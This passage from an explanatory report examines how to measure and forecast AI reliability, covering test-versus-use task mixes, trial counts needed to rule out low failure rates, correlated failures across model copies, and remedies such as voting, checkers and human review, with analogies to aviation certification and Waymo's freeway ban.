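The study also separates scale from release date, which few others do. Models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones by more on short tasks than on long ones, while newer models improved on older ones by about the same amount at every task length. A forecaster who uses the trend over release dates to predict the effect of a larger model could therefore overestimate the gain on long tasks.

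### Do test conditions match the conditions of use?

A failure rate depends on how often users make each kind of request, which software engineers call the operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue that benchmarks cannot establish reliability when their mix of tasks differs from that of real users.

A hypothetical model fails on 0.05% of routine requests and 1% of unusual ones. On a benchmark with 5% unusual requests, its overall failure rate is just under 0.1%. If 20% of real requests are unusual, the rate rises to 0.24%, and the model misses a 0.1% threshold that it met on the benchmark.

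The correction is easy when someone has measured both failure rates and knows the real mix. Often nobody has this information, especially for situations as rare as a freeway closure. Users also change what they ask for once a system becomes available, so even a good estimate of the mix goes out of date.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, so that one result doesn't affect the next. They say this assumption fails for agents with memory or long chains of tool use, which need different models of reliability. For example, an agent that stores a wrong customer address in its notes may repeat the mistake in every later task that uses those notes.

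### How many trials it takes to prove a low failure rate

Even after a model reaches a threshold, testers still have to demonstrate that it has. If the true failure rate is q, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a q of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

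| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours |

The last row would take a single aircraft about 340,000 years. Aircraft makers avoid such long tests by combining parts that fail independently. If each of two independent parts fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. Testing either part for 300,000 hours without a failure is enough to show its failure rate. By the same rule, 270 million miles of driving without a certain kind of crash would show only that such crashes happen less than once every 90 million miles.

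To be likely to pass the test, a model must also be much more reliable than the threshold requires. A model that fails exactly 0.1% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. For a 95% chance, its true failure rate has to be about 58 times lower. If the failure rate halves every six months, a model that has just met the threshold needs almost three more years to reach that level. A larger test reduces the delay. With 30,000 trials, the tester can allow up to 20 failures, and a model with half the threshold failure rate passes about 92% of the time.

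The trials must also be independent draws from the tasks that users bring. Running 30 tasks 100 times each gives 3,000 results, but if the model always succeeds or always fails on each task, those results contain only 30 independent observations. The tester could rule out only failure rates above about 10%, rather than above 0.1%. A test therefore needs more distinct tasks when the model is more consistent from run to run.

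Strictly, the count restarts with each new version of the model. Retraining changes which questions a model gets wrong, as the PolyPythias runs showed, so a clean record for the old version is weak evidence about the new one. The FAA is less strict with aircraft. It asks how a modification affects the existing safety assessment, and sometimes the manufacturer can simply state that the assessment still applies. This works when engineers can show which parts a change leaves alone, which is hard for a neural network because training may adjust every weight.

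Evidence from earlier versions can still count. The method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues lets an assessor include prior knowledge and calculate results for a range of plausible starting assumptions. If the conclusion holds across the range, fewer new trials may be enough. But after a test with no failures, the starting assumptions can strongly affect the estimate, and the assessor has to defend them.

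### Failures too rare to see in a test

One way around the 3/n rule is to estimate probabilities instead of counting failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely a model was to produce a specified harmful output in response to each test query. Such a probability can be far too small for the output to appear in a few samples. The highest probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, which let the researchers forecast the worst cases in a set of queries up to 1,000 times larger than the one they tested.

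A company could test thousands of queries and estimate what to expect from millions, which could reveal a risk before anyone sees it happen. But the company has to know which behavior to look for, so the method would probably miss a kind of failure that nobody had thought to specify. The later queries also have to resemble the test queries.

Errors in the answer key can also hide real failures. If the key is wrong on 1% of questions, even a perfect model appears to fail 1% of the time. Researchers may then blame the benchmark for all the remaining failures and stop looking at them.

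Vendrow and colleagues tested whether models' remaining benchmark errors were just noise in the data in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). They revised questions from 15 popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguous wording. The best models of the time still failed on some simple tasks, including elementary-school mathematics problems, so some of the errors that looked like noise were real model failures. A forecaster would need similarly clean data to measure a failure rate of 0.1%.

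### Failures that every copy shares

Two systems with the same failure rate can pose very different risks. Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent each handle one task a day and fail 0.1% of the time. If the failures are independent, about ten tasks fail on a typical day, and people can correct them. If the failures come from a situation that affects every copy at once, such as a changed date format, there may be no failures for 1,000 days and then 10,000 in one day.

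Shared failures also weaken backups. If three systems each fail 1% of the time independently, the majority is wrong 0.03% of the time. If half of each system's failures are common to all three, the majority is wrong about 0.5% of the time, or 17 times as often. Eliminating the independent failures would barely lower that rate.

Aviation has long dealt with the problem of parts failing together. The FAA warns that independence "may not exist in the practical sense" and asks for separate studies of what could make several parts fail at once, including design errors, maintenance mistakes and fire. Three copies of one language model share all their weights, so such a study would likely conclude that they are not independent.

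### How a system can meet a threshold before its model does

A reliability threshold usually applies to a whole system, which may also include repeated attempts, automatic checks and people, but the forecasting argument covers only the model. How much these additions help depends on whether the model's failures are random or fixed. The table compares two invented models that both fail 10% of the time. One fails at random on any task, and the other always fails on the same tenth of tasks.

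| Remedy | Random failures | Fixed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of nine attempts | 0.09% | 10% |
| Checker that catches 99% of failures | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Declining the kinds of task that failed in testing | 10% | close to 0%, if the system can recognize them |

Voting cuts random failures by a factor of more than 100, at nine times the running cost. In the third illustration, with 10⁷ times today's training computation, systematic error is below 0.1% and almost all the remaining error is variance. Averaging 97 answers would bring the total down to 0.1%, whereas a single answer would need 10²⁰ times today's training computation to reach that level. Slow-shrinking variance is therefore a serious obstacle only where a system can't repeat or combine its attempts, and even an agent can vote on an action before carrying it out.

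Checking works on both kinds of failure if the checker doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the model. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time, and a checker catches 99% of those failures but also rejects 5% of good results. People would have to redo about 14% of the tasks, and 0.1% of tasks would go through with an undetected error. On the first illustration's trend, the model alone would take another 3.3 years to reach that error rate. Such a checker may already exist for software with thorough automatic tests. It's much harder to build one for medical advice, where judging an answer can take as much skill as writing it.

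Human review can also count toward a threshold, but only to the extent that reviewers can realistically do it. The FAA gives manufacturers credit for crew actions that pilots can perform without exceptional skill or strength and without neglecting other safety tasks. The assessment must consider what information pilots receive, how complicated the action is and how long they take to respond. A reviewer who gets ten seconds to approve each of an AI agent's actions might fail a similar assessment. People may also become less attentive as failures get rarer, so a reviewer who catches 90% of a poor model's errors may catch a smaller share of a good model's.

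Declining tasks is most useful against fixed failures. Automated vehicles already depend on it. Regulators approve them for defined conditions, and in the European Union, authorities also test what a vehicle does when it reaches the limits of those conditions. But a rule against entering closed construction zones doesn't help if the vehicle doesn't notice that it has entered one.

Regulators and companies can restrict where an AI system operates. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets, although California's order covered only that state. Its cars kept running on ordinary streets in California. The state will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, which could happen well before the company's software meets any general reliability threshold for driving.
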